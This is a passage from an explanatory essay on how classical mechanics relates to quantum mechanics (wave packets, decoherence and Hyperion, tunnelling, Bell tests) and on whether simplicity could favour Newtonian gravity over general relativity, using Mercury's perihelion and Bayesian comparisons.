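Both equations hold exactly, for every state. But a classical body at ⟨x⟩ would feel F(⟨x⟩), the force at the average position, whereas Ehrenfest's second equation contains ⟨F(x)⟩, the average of the force over all the places where the particle might be. Expanding the force around ⟨x⟩ gives the difference:

⟨F(x)⟩ = F(⟨x⟩) + ½F″(⟨x⟩)(Δx)² + …

where Δx is the standard deviation of position and F″ is the second derivative of the force. The term in the first derivative drops out because deviations on either side of the average cancel. The correction is zero if the force is constant or varies linearly with position, as the pull of an ideal spring does. For other forces, the wave packet (a wave function concentrated in one region) has to be narrow. If the force falls off as the inverse square of the distance r from a centre, the first correction is 3(Δx/r)²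 of the force itself, for a spread along the line to the centre. A packet whose width is one per cent of that distance therefore feels an average force 0.03 per cent stronger than the classical one.

*Quantum Chaos and Quantum-Classical Correspondence* quotes the physicist Albert Messiah's two conditions for a classical picture: the averages must follow the classical laws to a good approximation, and the wave packet must start and stay small compared with the dimensions of the problem.

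Meeting Messiah's conditions is not quite the same as behaving classically. In *The Quantum Mechanics of Hyperion*, Wiebe and Ballentine point out that the same series of corrections applies to a classical probability distribution, in which each possible particle obeys Newton's laws but nobody knows which one is real. The mean position of a wide distribution can also depart from a Newtonian path, so a failure of the conditions need not reveal anything quantum. A system can also meet the conditions and still show quantum behaviour. For a particle on an ideal spring, ⟨x⟩ follows the classical path exactly in every state, yet a measurement of the particle's energy can only give ħω/2, 3ħω/2, 5ħω/2 and so on, where ω is the angular frequency, whereas classical mechanics allows any energy from zero upwards.

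### How fast a wave packet spreads

A free particle shows how much mass matters. By the uncertainty principle, a packet of width σ contains a range of momenta of about ħ/σ, and so a range of velocities of about ħ/(mσ). The faster parts draw ahead of the slower ones. Schlosshauer, in *Classicality, the ensemble interpretation, and decoherence*, gives the width of a bell-shaped packet after a time t:

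σ(t) = σ√(1 + ħ²t²/(m²σ⁴))

An electron has a mass of about 10⁻³⁰ kilograms. If its packet starts one ångström wide (10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the size of an atom), ħt/(mσ²) reaches 10¹⁶ after one second, and the packet is then about a thousand kilometres wide. For a one-gram body with the same initial width, ħt/(mσ²) is only 10⁻¹¹ after one second. Its packet takes about 3,000 years to widen by 41 per cent, and would be about half a millimetre wide after a time equal to the present age of the universe.

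In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger hoped to identify particles with narrow wave packets. According to Schlosshauer, the main obstacle was that wave packets spread. An electron leaves a spot on a screen even if its wave packet has spread to a width of a thousand kilometres.

A classical cloud of free particles with the same initial range of positions and velocities as a quantum wave packet would widen at exactly the same rate, so free spreading alone doesn't make the two theories' statistics differ. The theories differ about what the cloud represents. In classical mechanics, each particle always has a definite position, and nothing prevents someone from preparing a narrower cloud with a smaller range of velocities.

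### Why a small Planck's constant is not enough

Textbooks often say that classical mechanics is the limit of quantum mechanics as ħ goes to zero. Since ħ is a constant with units of energy multiplied by time, this can only mean that ħ becomes small relative to some quantity with the same units, called an action. Landsman, in *Between classical and quantum*, uses the ratio ħ/(λ√(2mε)), where m is the particle's mass, ε is a typical energy and λ is a typical length over which the potential energy changes. This ratio is about 1 for the electron in a hydrogen atom and about 10⁻³⁰ for a one-gram marble rolling at a metre per second in a bowl ten centimetres across.

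The ratio looks like the quantum counterpart of GM/(rc²), but a small value doesn't guarantee classical behaviour. The uncertainty principle requires ΔxΔp to be at least ħ/2. *The Geometry of Reduction* (2018) points out that this is only a lower bound, so a state can be arbitrarily wide however small ħ becomes. To recover classical paths, one must also require the spreads in position and momentum to shrink.

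Some of the wide states have no classical counterpart. Suppose that a wave function is a superposition, or combination, of two narrow packets in different places, w and z, with weights a and b. Landsman shows that as ħ goes to zero, the average of any suitable classical quantity f approaches |a|²f(w) + |b|²f(z). This is also the average for a classical particle that is either at w, with probability |a|², or at z, with probability |b|². The limit is therefore a probability distribution over classical states rather than a single one. It doesn't explain why anyone who looks finds the particle in just one place, which Landsman calls the problem of getting from "and" to "or".

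The physicist Michael Berry raised a mathematical objection. He held that a less general theory must appear as a special case of a more general one when some dimensionless number approaches zero, but that this often fails because the limit is singular, meaning that the quantities of interest do not approach the values they have when the number is exactly zero. Wave functions typically contain a factor of the form e^(iS/ħ), where S is an action that varies from place to place. As ħ shrinks, this factor oscillates ever faster without approaching any value. For example, when a beam passes through two equal slits, the intensity on a screen beyond them varies between zero and four times the intensity from one slit. Reducing ħ pushes the bright and dark fringes closer together, but the intensity at any fixed point keeps varying between these extremes. Only the average over a small region approaches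 the classical value, which is twice the intensity from one slit.

*On the Classical Limit of Quantum Mechanics* shows that whether the limit exists depends on which quantities one follows. If one writes the wave function ψ as R e^(iS/ħ), R and S can each approach a limit even though ψ does not, and their limits obey classical equations for a flow of probability and for the action of a moving particle.

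### Hyperion

Chaotic motion creates a further difficulty, because time matters as well as size. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 in each "Lyapunov time". A quantum packet in such a system stretches at the same rate. Zurek and Paz, in *Why We Don't Need Quantum Planetary Dynamics*, estimate that an isolated chaotic system stops behaving classically after a time of about

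Lyapunov time × ln(A/ħ)

where A is an action typical of the system. For regular motion, the corresponding time grows as a power of A/ħ, which makes it enormous for large bodies. A logarithm grows very slowly. Hyperion, a moon of Saturn some 400 kilometres long, tumbles chaotically with a Lyapunov time of about two orbits, or 42 days. Zurek and Paz deliberately chose a large value for A and still found that Hyperion should remain classical for only about 20 years. If ħ were a million times smaller, the moon would gain only another 19 months.

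After that time, the wave function of an isolated Hyperion would be a superposition of very different orientations. Hyperion is billions of years old, but it looked like an ordinary tumbling rock when the Voyager 2 spacecraft passed it.

Zurek and Paz explain this by decoherence. When a system in a superposition interacts with its surroundings, the parts of the superposition lose the definite phase relation that interference requires. Light, dust and gas bounce off Hyperion differently depending on which way it is facing, so they carry away information about its orientation. Revealing interference between two orientations would then require measuring the moon together with all the scattered light, dust and gas. Measurements on the moon alone give the same results as if it had a single, unknown orientation.

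Decoherence is extremely fast for large objects. In the model that Zurek and Paz use, it takes

τ_D = τ_R (λ_T/Δx)²

where τ_R is the time in which friction with the surroundings slows the body, Δx is the distance between the two superposed positions, and λ_T = ħ/√(2mkT) is a length that depends on the temperature T (k is Boltzmann's constant). For a one-gram body at room temperature and positions a centimetre apart, (λ_T/Δx)² is about 10⁻⁴¹. Even if friction took the age of the universe to slow the body, decoherence would take less than 10⁻²² seconds.

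Wiebe and Ballentine deny that Hyperion needs decoherence to behave classically. They argue that because quantum mechanics predicts probabilities, Zurek and Paz should have compared them with the probabilities for a cloud of classical paths, not with a single path. They modelled a satellite spinning about a fixed axis while Saturn's gravity twists it, and followed both the quantum state and up to 20 million classical satellites. In units of Hyperion's moment of inertia divided by its orbital period, ħ is 9 × 10⁻⁵⁸, far too small for a computer to handle. They therefore ran the model with larger values, down to about a thousandth, and extrapolated.

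In the chaotic runs, the difference between the quantum and classical averages of angular momentum grew exponentially at first, then levelled off. Its maximum varied as the two-thirds power of the relative value of ħ. For Hyperion this implies a difference of about 5 × 10⁻³⁷, compared with an average of about 8 in the same units. That figure is uncertain because it extrapolates a fitted curve over more than fifty powers of ten. But even if the difference varied only as the cube root, it would be around 10⁻¹⁹, which is still negligible.

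The full probability distributions match less closely. The quantum distribution has extremely fine ripples on top of the smooth classical curve, and these remain as ħ shrinks. Wiebe and Ballentine calculate that an observer would have to measure Hyperion's rotation to about 10⁻⁶⁰ radians per second to see them. Collisions with interplanetary dust would almost erase the ripples, but in their view this decoherence destroys only a structure that no one could have observed.

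Schlosshauer argues that the two sides of the dispute are answering different questions. Wiebe and Ballentine assume that a quantum state describes only the statistics of many similar systems, and they compare statistics for one quantity that also makes sense classically. Zurek asks why nobody can detect Hyperion's superposition of orientations, since some measurement, however exotic, would always reveal it if Hyperion were isolated. Schlosshauer concludes that the simulations do not weaken the case for decoherence. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) also sides with decoherence, on the grounds that the environment destroys the phase relations long before they could suppress Hyperion's chaos.

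Wiebe and Ballentine's answer seems sufficient if the question is only what astronomers will record. But a realist also wants to know whether Hyperion has one orientation when nobody is looking, and neither their answer nor decoherence settles that. Decoherence explains why states narrow in both position and momentum survive contact with the environment, and why interference between very different states is practically impossible to detect. But the moon and its surroundings together are still in a superposition that contains every orientation. Explaining why one result occurs requires an interpretation or modification of quantum mechanics, such as Bohmian mechanics, the many-worlds interpretation or a theory in which wave functions collapse.

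### What kind of reduction is this?

Landsman distinguishes three routes from quantum to classical physics: making ħ relatively small, making the number of particles very large, and decoherence together with a related method that assigns probabilities to whole histories. Landsman thinks none is enough alone, but a combination might be. The first two yield classical physics only for certain states and certain measurable quantities. Decoherence may then explain why the systems around us are in those states and why we measure those quantities. On this view, the world appears classical because we don't observe most of the states and quantities that quantum mechanics allows.

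Joshua Rosaler, in *"Formal" vs. "Empirical" Approaches to Quantum-Classical Reduction* (2015), argues that much of the disagreement comes from using one word, "reduction", for two relations. Formal reduction holds when the mathematics of one theory is a special or limiting case of the mathematics of the other, so whether it holds is a purely mathematical question. Empirical reduction requires that whenever a classical model describes a real system well, some quantum model describes the same system at least as accurately. Establishing this also requires knowing which real systems classical mechanics describes well, how accurately, and for how long.

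Rosaler argues that Berry's singular limits may block formal reduction but do not block empirical reduction. The mathematics of singular limits usually concerns isolated systems with a variable ħ, whereas any real golf ball has a fixed ħ, a fixed mass and constant contact with the air. Rosaler instead treats the ball and its environment as one quantum system. Their interaction divides the total wave function into branches, and in each branch the ball has a narrow wave packet. A version of Ehrenfest's theorem for non-isolated systems then implies that, as long as the range of positions across the branches stays small, nearly all the probability belongs to branches in which the ball follows a Newtonian path, apart from tiny fluctuations.

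*The quasiclassical realms of this quantum universe* (2008) objects that derivations from Ehrenfest's theorem deal with isolated systems and posit the variables that behave classically. This approach also answers that objection, because in Rosaler's account interaction with the environment picks out those variables. But some steps rest on results that physicists have proved only for particular models and expect to hold more widely. Rosaler also leaves it to an interpretation of quantum mechanics to explain why we see one branch. And physicists have to check, for each kind of system, that the quantum description stays accurate for at least as long as the classical one does. Chaos shortens that time, although it also shortens the time for which anyone can predict a classical path from imperfect measurements.

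The philosopher Benjamin Feintzeig has defended the limit as a statement about approximation. The numerical value of ħ depends on the units, so a sequence of smaller and smaller values can describe the real world in units suited to larger and larger scales. Fletcher reads the Newtonian limit in much the same way, as a change of units rather than a series of imaginary worlds with faster light. *Quantization as a Categorical Equivalence* (2024) adds that, in the cases it considers, the algebras of quantum quantities for different non-zero values of ħ all have the same structure, as one would expect if only the units had changed.

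When ħ is small, quantum quantities multiply approximately as classical ones do. Position times momentum equals momentum times position in classical mechanics, while in quantum mechanics the two products differ by iħ. *Classical Limits of Unbounded Quantities by Strict Quantization* (2020) makes the approximation precise. For any two classical quantities A and B, any state, and any positive tolerance, there is a threshold for ħ below which the average of the product of their quantum versions differs from the average of the quantum version of AB by less than the tolerance. For bounded quantities, the same threshold can work for every state. For unbounded quantities, such as position, the general result allows the threshold to depend on the state, though stronger results exist for some of them.

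*The Geometry of Reduction* objects that changing the units leaves the width of the state unexplained, and so doesn't explain why a particular body follows a Newtonian path. That seems right, but it limits Feintzeig's account more than it refutes it, because a limit can show how the mathematics of the two theories fits together even if something else explains why golf balls are in suitable states. *The classical limit of a state on the Weyl algebra* (2017) itself warns that sending ħ to zero is only one of many ways to make the classical limit precise. The empirical relation between the theories matters more than the mathematical one for choosing between them, because when theories agree within a domain, they agree about real systems.

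### Hydrogen and tunnelling

Where the theories disagree, the difference is often much larger than a small correction. Classical mechanics, combined with classical electromagnetism, predicts that an electron circling a proton must radiate, lose energy and spiral inwards. Starting from the normal size of a hydrogen atom, it should reach the proton in about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds, so no hydrogen atom could last.

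In quantum mechanics, confining the electron to a region of size r gives it a momentum of about ħ/r and so a kinetic energy of about ħ²/(2mr²). The electrical energy is −e²/(4πε₀r), where e is the electron's charge and ε₀ is the electric constant. As r shrinks, the kinetic energy rises faster than the electrical energy falls, and the total is lowest at r = 4πε₀ħ²/(me²), or 0.53 ångströms. At that point it is −13.6 electronvolts, and the electron has no lower state to fall into. This rough argument happens to give the exact lowest energy. Solving Schrödinger's equation gives the others:

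E_n = −13.6/n² electronvolts, with n = 1, 2, 3, …

When the electron in a hydrogen atom drops from the third energy level to the second, it emits 1.89 electronvolts as light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres, which is the red line in hydrogen's spectrum. A classical electron spiralling inwards would emit a continuous range of frequencies.

The classical theory is more accurate for large n. When an electron drops from level 100 to level 99, the frequency of the light differs by only about 1.5 per cent from that of a classical orbit with the energy of level 100. Niels Bohr used this kind of agreement as a guide in building quantum theory. Yet an electron in level 100 is in a state with no classical counterpart. Its probability distribution doesn't change with time, so it isn't moving round the proton like a planet.

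Tunnelling is another effect that classical mechanics rules out. A classical particle with energy E cannot cross a barrier whose height V is greater than E. A quantum particle gets through a barrier of width L with a probability roughly proportional to

e^(−2L√(2m(V − E))/ħ)

For an electron one electronvolt short of the energy needed to clear a barrier one nanometre wide, the exponential factor in the tunnelling probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, large enough for a stream of electrons to produce a measurable current. The scanning tunnelling microscope uses such a current to map the atoms on a surface. In 1928 George Gamow, and independently Ronald Gurney and Edward Condon, used tunnelling to explain how particles escape from radioactive nuclei without enough energy to clear the barrier that holds them in. For a one-gram marble one millimetre short of clearing a hump one centimetre wide, the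 factor is about e^(−3 × 10²⁸).

The formula also illustrates Berry's singular limit. As ħ approaches zero, an expression of the form e^(−C/ħ), where C is a positive constant, goes to zero faster than any power of ħ. Adding corrections proportional to ħ, ħ², ħ³ and so on to classical mechanics therefore never produces tunnelling, however many terms are included. By contrast, the advance of Mercury's perihelion appears in the first relativistic correction to Newtonian gravity.

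### Interference, from electrons to lumps of metal

Matter also interferes with itself. A particle with momentum mv has a wavelength of h/(mv), where h = 2πħ, and it produces fringes when it can reach a detector by two routes. Nature's *原子カラムが作る電子の二重スリット*, a Japanese summary of a 2026 experiment, reports that a focused electron beam produced fringes when it struck two columns of silicon atoms 1.36 ångströms apart, which served as the two slits. In *Researchers shrink double-slit experiment to atomic scale*, Jarman (2026) describes the crystal as an atomic-scale interferometer that makes local arrangements of atoms directly visible.

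Experiments with heavy particles test whether interference continues as objects get larger. Heavy particles have short wavelengths, and they must not reveal their path by colliding with gas or emitting light. The review *Colloquium* (2011) stresses that in such experiments the whole particle interferes as a single entity. In 2019 Yaakov Fein and colleagues in Vienna reported interference of molecules heavier than 25,000 daltons (one dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom). *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats* (Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues, 2025) reported interference of lumps of sodium that averaged 172,000 daltons. Each was about 8 nanometres across and contained more than 7,000 atoms.

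The sodium particles flew at about 160 metres per second through three gratings, each nearly a metre from the next. The gratings were standing waves of ultraviolet light with a period of 133 nanometres. Bright regions in the first grating knocked electrons out of some particles, which the team removed, so only particles that passed through the narrow gaps between those regions remained. The second grating shifted the phase of each particle's wave. The third was a movable mask, and the team counted the particles that passed through it at each position. The count rose and fell with a visibility of up to 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no fringes) to 1 (completely dark fringes between the bright ones).

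Fringes alone would not have refuted classical mechanics, because classical particles passing through a row of gratings also cast a striped shadow, and the second grating can focus them like a row of small lenses. Pedalino and colleagues therefore varied the laser power in the second grating and compared the fringes' visibility with the predictions of both theories, each multiplied by 0.78 to allow for imperfections in the apparatus. The measurements followed the quantum curve and clearly differed from the classical one.

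Much heavier sodium particles, from 400,000 to a million daltons, gave stronger fringes, with a visibility of 0.66, but these did not distinguish the theories. The phase effect of the second grating is proportional to sin(πξ) in the quantum calculation and to πξ in the classical one. Here ξ is the distance between gratings multiplied by the particle's wavelength and divided by the square of the grating's period. At 172,000 daltons, sin(πξ) is about 0.57 and πξ about 2.53. At a million daltons and the same speed, they are 0.42 and 0.44. The heavier particles have shorter wavelengths, so ξ is smaller, and the sine of a small angle is nearly equal to the angle. Pedalino and colleagues calculate that slowing the particles to about 25 metres per second would separate the predictions again, even above a million daltons. As with the GPS clocks, whether the theories give the same predictions for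 an object depends on the test.

### Bell's inequality

Interference shows that a single particle doesn't behave like a classical one. In 1964 John Bell showed that pairs of particles can reveal a conflict with a much wider class of theories. Suppose that two particles fly apart to two distant laboratories. One laboratory measures either A or A′, the other measures either B or B′, and every result is +1 or −1. Suppose also that each particle carries values that fix the result of either measurement, and that the choice made in one laboratory affects neither the values nor the result in the other. Then consider the combination

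AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is +2 or −2. The expression is therefore +2 or −2 for every pair, and its average over many pairs lies between −2 and +2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to 2√2, or about 2.83, for suitably prepared pairs.

Experimenters have found violations since the 1970s. In 2015 a team in Delft measured 2.42 ± 0.20 with electron spins 1.3 kilometres apart. The team chose and completed the measurements too quickly for light to travel between the laboratories. The result counts against any theory that combines pre-existing values with purely local influences, provided that the choice of measurements is independent of those values. Classical mechanics doesn't require influences to be local, since Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, but no known classical force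 could link the two measurements in a way that would produce this result.

### How the two pairs compare

In both pairs, the newer theory explains why the older one works where it does, and the older theory fails badly elsewhere. Neither pair has a sharp boundary between the conditions where its theories agree and those where they differ. Better clocks narrow the range in which measurements can't distinguish the two theories of gravity, and experiments with slower sodium particles would do the same for classical and quantum mechanics.

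Classical and quantum mechanics are nevertheless less closely related than Newtonian gravity and general relativity. For a planet in a weak field, the same two ratios limit the Newtonian error in its position, its speed and the force on it, and the post-Newtonian expansion supplies the corrections. Newtonian gravity and general relativity also both give the planet a definite path. Quantum mechanics gives one only with a suitable state, usually an environment that keeps it suitable, and some account of why a single outcome occurs. Physicists can calculate how well classical and quantum mechanics agree about a golf ball while still disagreeing about why there is a single outcome.

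Classical and quantum mechanics disagree about large objects as well as small ones. Both correctly predict how a table moves as a whole when it slides across the floor. But the table is solid because of the quantum mechanics of its electrons, and under classical mechanics it could not exist.

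## Does simplicity leave the choice between Newton and Einstein open?

Engineers and astronomers still calculate with Newton's theory of gravity, and most people who have learned both theories would call Newton's the simpler. General relativity fits the observations better. One could argue that the evidence therefore leaves the choice open, because simplicity and accuracy both count in a theory's favour and there is no rule for weighing one against the other. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn held that scientists share values such as accuracy and simplicity but may reasonably weigh them differently. If so, one person may choose Newton's theory for its simplicity and another Einstein's for its accuracy, and no observation will show that either person is mistaken.

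### Why there is no tie to break

The reply to this argument has four steps:

1. Evidence leaves the choice between two theories underdetermined only if it supports both equally well.
2. Newtonian gravity and general relativity predict different results for some observations, such as the advance of Mercury's perihelion.
3. Astronomers and physicists have made some of those observations, and the results agree with general relativity and disagree with Newtonian gravity.
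4. So the evidence supports general relativity more strongly, and the choice between these two theories is not underdetermined, however much they differ in simplicity.

Simplicity can decide between theories that look equally good on other grounds, but Newtonian gravity and general relativity do not. Most accounts of how scientists choose theories give simplicity this tie-breaking role, according to McAllister (1991) in *The Simplicity of Theories*.

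Someone could deny step 1 by counting simplicity as a reason for belief in its own right, as Swinburne does. Newton's theory might then make up in simplicity what it lacks in evidence, but the gap in evidence is very large. In 1921 the best figure for the unexplained part of Mercury's advance was 41.6 arcseconds per century, with a standard deviation of about 2.0. Newton's theory without any additions predicts zero, which is 20.8 standard deviations away. If measurement errors follow the usual bell curve, the observed value is about 10⁹⁴ times more probable on Einstein's theory than on Newton's. That number can't be taken literally, because large errors are more common in practice than the bell curve implies. Still, it's hard to see how a shorter set of equations could compensate for even a small fraction of it. It is reasonable to draw a smooth curve that narrowly misses the data points,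 because random error could easily explain the misses, but random error could not explain a miss as large as Newton's.

Step 3 depends on the measurements of the anomaly, which can no longer reasonably be doubted. A sceptic could fairly have doubted them in the nineteenth century, when estimates of its size were still changing. According to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*, Le Verrier put it at 38 arcseconds per century in 1859, and Simon Newcomb, with better data and calculations, at 42.95 in 1882. In *Precession of Mercury's Perihelion from Ranging to the MESSENGER Spacecraft*, Park, Folkner and colleagues (2017) used radio signals to track a spacecraft in orbit around Mercury. Their model matched the measured distances to within about 0.8 metres, and they found a total advance of 575.3100 ± 0.0015 arcseconds per century, excluding the apparent shift caused by the turning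 of the Earth's axis.

Step 2 is the easiest to attack. A defender of Newton's theory can keep his law of gravity and change the auxiliary assumptions about what pulls on Mercury, or change the law very slightly and still call it Newtonian. Astronomers tried both, and their attempts need a longer answer.

### Which theory is simpler?

The tempting argument also assumes that Newton's theory is the simpler one. Whether it is depends on the sense of "simple":

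| Sense of simplicity | Newtonian gravity | General relativity | Simpler theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations for the field | One, linear | Six independent equations, non-linear | Newton's |
| Free constants | G | G and c | Newton's, or neither |
| Kinds of entity | Matter, space, time, gravitational force | Matter, spacetime | Einstein's |
| Unexplained coincidences | Inertial mass equals gravitational mass | This one disappears | Einstein's |
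| Ease of calculation | Often easy | Usually hard | Newton's |

Nicholas Maxwell (2000), in *Simplicity*, calls the comparison of Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity the classic case of simplicity's ambiguity. Newton's theory needs one equation for the gravitational field. That equation is linear, so the pull of two bodies together is the sum of their separate pulls. In general relativity the gravitational field has energy, and energy curves spacetime, so the field acts on itself and the effects of two bodies do not add up in this way. This also makes the equations much harder to solve.

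Counting equations is an unreliable guide to simplicity, because the count depends on notation. Einstein's equation fits on one line. Maxwell repeats an example from the physicist Richard Feynman, who imagined a universe with a million million unrelated laws. If each law is written as a quantity that must equal zero, and A is the sum of the squares of those quantities, then the single equation "A = 0" expresses all the laws of that universe.

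The theories differ little in how many constants they need. Newton's law contains G, and general relativity contains G and c, but a theory of light already needs c. Cosmologists usually add another constant to Einstein's equation to account for the accelerating expansion of the universe, but one can add a similar term to Newton's theory.

General relativity has fewer kinds of entity than Newtonian gravity, because it has no gravitational force in addition to matter and spacetime. Maxwell argues that this greater unity matters more than the number of equations, and that once one accepts gravity as curvature, Einstein's equations are about the simplest available. He avoids Feynman's trick by comparing theories' claims about the world and ignoring how they are written.

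Newton-Cartan theory casts doubt on this verdict, because it makes Newton's predictions but treats gravity as curvature, as Einstein's theory does. If its claims about the world are the same as those of Newton's original theory, then by Maxwell's own standard the two are equally unified, and much of Einstein's advantage disappears. If its claims are different, Einstein's theory is more unified than Newton's original but not obviously more unified than Newton-Cartan theory.

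The coincidence in the table concerns two roles that mass plays in Newton's theory. A body's inertial mass measures how strongly it resists acceleration, and its gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. A body's acceleration in free fall is the field strength multiplied by the ratio of its gravitational mass to its inertial mass. Nothing in Newton's theory requires that ratio to be the same for lead and for wood. Experiments show that it is, to very high precision, and Newton set the two masses equal. In general relativity, the path of a falling body does not depend on what the body is made of, so the equality follows from the basic idea of the theory. It follows in the same way in Newton-Cartan theory.

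McAllister concludes from cases like this that to rank theories by simplicity, one must specify both a form of simplicity and a degree of it. Copernicus's astronomy is simpler than Kepler's in one form, because it uses circles, which take half as many numbers to specify as ellipses. Kepler's is simpler in another, because it needs fewer curves for each planet. Unless people first agree on which form matters most, the supporters of almost any theory can truthfully call it the simplest.

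So it isn't clear that Newton's theory has an advantage in simplicity to weigh against Einstein's accuracy. But the four-step reply would work just as well if Newton's theory were simpler in every sense.

### Using Newton's theory without believing it

Newton's advantage is clearest in ease of calculation, which explains why people still use his theory. For two bodies orbiting each other, Newton's equations have an exact solution that students learn in their first years at university. Nobody has found an exact general solution to this problem in general relativity, so physicists have to use large computers to calculate how two black holes merge.

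The simplicity of Newton's theory is a good reason to calculate with it but a poor reason to believe it. An engineer who uses Newton's law to calculate the load on a bridge has to believe only that the law's error is too small to matter. General relativity implies that it is, because GM/(rc²) at the Earth's surface is less than one part in a billion. Someone who fully accepts Einstein's theory therefore has an excellent reason to use Newton's. A surveyor can likewise treat a field as flat without taking a position on the shape of the Earth. People still use Newton's theory because it is easier to calculate with, and they use it when it is accurate enough. Its continued use therefore doesn't show, as is sometimes suggested, that the choice between the theories is still open.

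### Vulcan and other repairs

*Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* describes two ways astronomers tried to explain Mercury's motion without giving up Newton's theory. Some looked for unseen matter near the Sun, and others altered the law of gravitation.

Le Verrier, whose calculations had led to the discovery of Neptune, naturally suspected another unseen planet. It would orbit closer to the Sun than Mercury does, and astronomers named it Vulcan before anyone had found it. Berche and Medina estimate the effect of each outer planet on Mercury by treating the planet as a ring of matter spread along its orbit. For an inner planet, the same method gives an advance of approximately

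(3π/2)(m/M)(r/p)²

radians per orbit, where m is the inner planet's mass, r is its distance from the Sun, M is the Sun's mass, and p is 55.46 million kilometres, the quantity a(1 − e²) for Mercury. The advance depends only on the product mr², so a light planet far from the Sun would do as well as a heavy one close to it. At a third of Mercury's average distance, Vulcan would need about five times Mercury's mass.

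In 1859 a French doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported that a small dark spot had crossed the Sun. Le Verrier estimated the object's mass at a seventeenth of Mercury's. By the formula above, a planet of that mass at a third of Mercury's distance from the Sun would add only about half an arcsecond per century to Mercury's perihelion advance. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) likewise concludes that a planet of that mass, on any realistic orbit, cannot explain the anomaly. Nobody confirmed Lescarbault's sighting or later ones, and a planet massive enough to explain the anomaly should have been easy to see during eclipses.

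Even so, the idea can be adjusted further. *And if Vulcan was a primordial black hole of planetary-mass ?* (2025) proposes that Vulcan is a tiny black hole left over from the early universe, which would explain why nobody has seen it. But a black hole would still pull on the other planets. With Le Verrier's orbit for Vulcan, the calculated effects on Venus, Earth and Mars differ from those of general relativity by at least a factor of two. The paper nevertheless does not rule out the hypothesis and recommends long-term observations. That seems much too generous, since the motions of Earth and Mars are already among the best measured in astronomy.

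Other astronomers replaced the planet with rings of matter around the Sun. Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer at Columbia University who opposed relativity, was still defending rings in 1921. The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys replied that there was not enough matter near the Sun. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, add that Poor had miscalculated how a ring would affect the other inner planets. (William Jefferys, an astronomer, and Harold Jeffreys are different people.)

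A third proposal explained the anomaly by the Sun's shape, without hidden matter. A perfectly round Sun attracts the planets as if all its mass were at its centre. If the Sun bulges at its equator, its pull departs slightly from the inverse-square law, and Mercury's perihelion advances. The Sun does bulge, but Park and colleagues find that this contributes only 0.0286 arcseconds per century to the advance. The effect would have to be about 1,500 times larger to explain the whole anomaly, and Jefferys and Berger note that nineteenth-century astronomers could have detected a bulge that large.

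A heavier Venus could have explained the missing 43 arcseconds per century in the advance of Mercury's perihelion without new assumptions about the Sun or its surroundings. Venus already contributes about 278 arcseconds per century, so an extra 15 per cent of mass would be enough. But a heavier Venus would also pull harder on the Earth, and astronomers would have noticed the effect on the Earth's orbit.

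The American astronomer Asaph Hall altered the law itself. If gravity falls off as 1/rⁿ, a planet on a nearly circular orbit goes from one perihelion to the next while turning through an angle of

2π/√(3 − n)

This angle is one full turn when n is exactly 2. If n is slightly greater, the angle is slightly larger and the perihelion advances. Hall found that n = 2.00000016 produces Mercury's advance of 43 arcseconds.

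This exponent may look like the smallest possible change to Newton's theory, but it applies to everything that orbits. In Hall's law the advance per orbit is nearly the same for every planet. In general relativity it is proportional to 1/p, and for hidden matter close to the Sun, or a flattened Sun, it is roughly proportional to 1/p². Once each proposal has been fitted to Mercury, these rules give its predictions for the other planets, in arcseconds per century:

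| Planet | General relativity | Hall's law | Hidden matter or a flattened Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Venus | 8.6 | 17 | 4.4 |
| Earth | 3.8 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Mars | 1.4 | 5.5 | 0.3 |

Berche and Medina report that Hall's exponent spoiled the results for the other planets. It also failed for the Moon. The Moon orbits the Earth more than 1,300 times a century, so over that period Hall's law adds nearly 140 arcseconds to the motion of the orbit's closest point to the Earth. In 1903 the astronomer Ernest Brown showed that lunar observations ruled out so large an effect.

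The repaired theories are therefore not empirically equivalent to general relativity. Their predictions for Mercury match because astronomers adjusted them to fit its orbit, but their predictions for Venus, Earth and Mars differ. At worst, the choice was underdetermined until astronomers had measured those other orbits accurately enough to distinguish the theories.

A defender of Newtonian gravity could still restore data equivalence by adding a second repair for the Earth and a third for Mars. Answering this defender requires showing why, as Worrall holds, a result supports a repaired theory less than one that predicted it.

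### Jefferys and Berger's calculation

Jefferys and Berger show this with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data on one hypothesis divided by their probability on its rival. In their example, a friend who likes practical jokes tosses a coin five times and gets five heads. This result has probability 1 if the coin has two heads and 1/32 if it is fair. Both hypotheses are consistent with the result, but the Bayes factor favours the two-headed coin by 32 to 1, because a fair coin could have produced any of 32 equally likely sequences.

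Jefferys and Berger imagine an observer in the early 1920s who has Poor's figures for Mercury. Poor gave the unexplained advance as 41.6 arcseconds per century, with an error of 1.4. Jefferys and Berger take the 1.4 to be a "probable error", a measure astronomers then used, and convert it to a standard deviation of 2.0. Poor quoted general relativity's prediction as 42.9.

The advance can take any value on a continuous scale, so the calculation uses probability densities, which give the probability per arcsecond near a particular value. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, the density at a value a is

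(1/(s√(2π))) × e^(−(a − μ)²/(2s²))

If general relativity is true, the measured value should come from a bell curve with a mean of 42.9 and a standard deviation of 2.0. The observed 41.6 lies 0.65 standard deviations below the mean, where the density is 0.16. The density would have been 0.20 if the measurement had matched the prediction exactly.

The rival is what Jefferys and Berger call a "fudged Newtonian" theory, which is Newton's theory with an adjustable addition such as Vulcan or Hall's exponent. To calculate its density at 41.6, they need to estimate how large an effect someone would have expected from the addition before seeing Mercury's orbit. Newton's theory was so well established that small effects were more likely than large ones, so they use a bell curve centred on zero. They give it a standard deviation of 50 because an effect of 100 arcseconds per century would also have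 visibly disturbed Venus, Earth and Mars. Measurement error widens the curve to √(50² + 2²) = 50.04, which gives a density of 0.0056.

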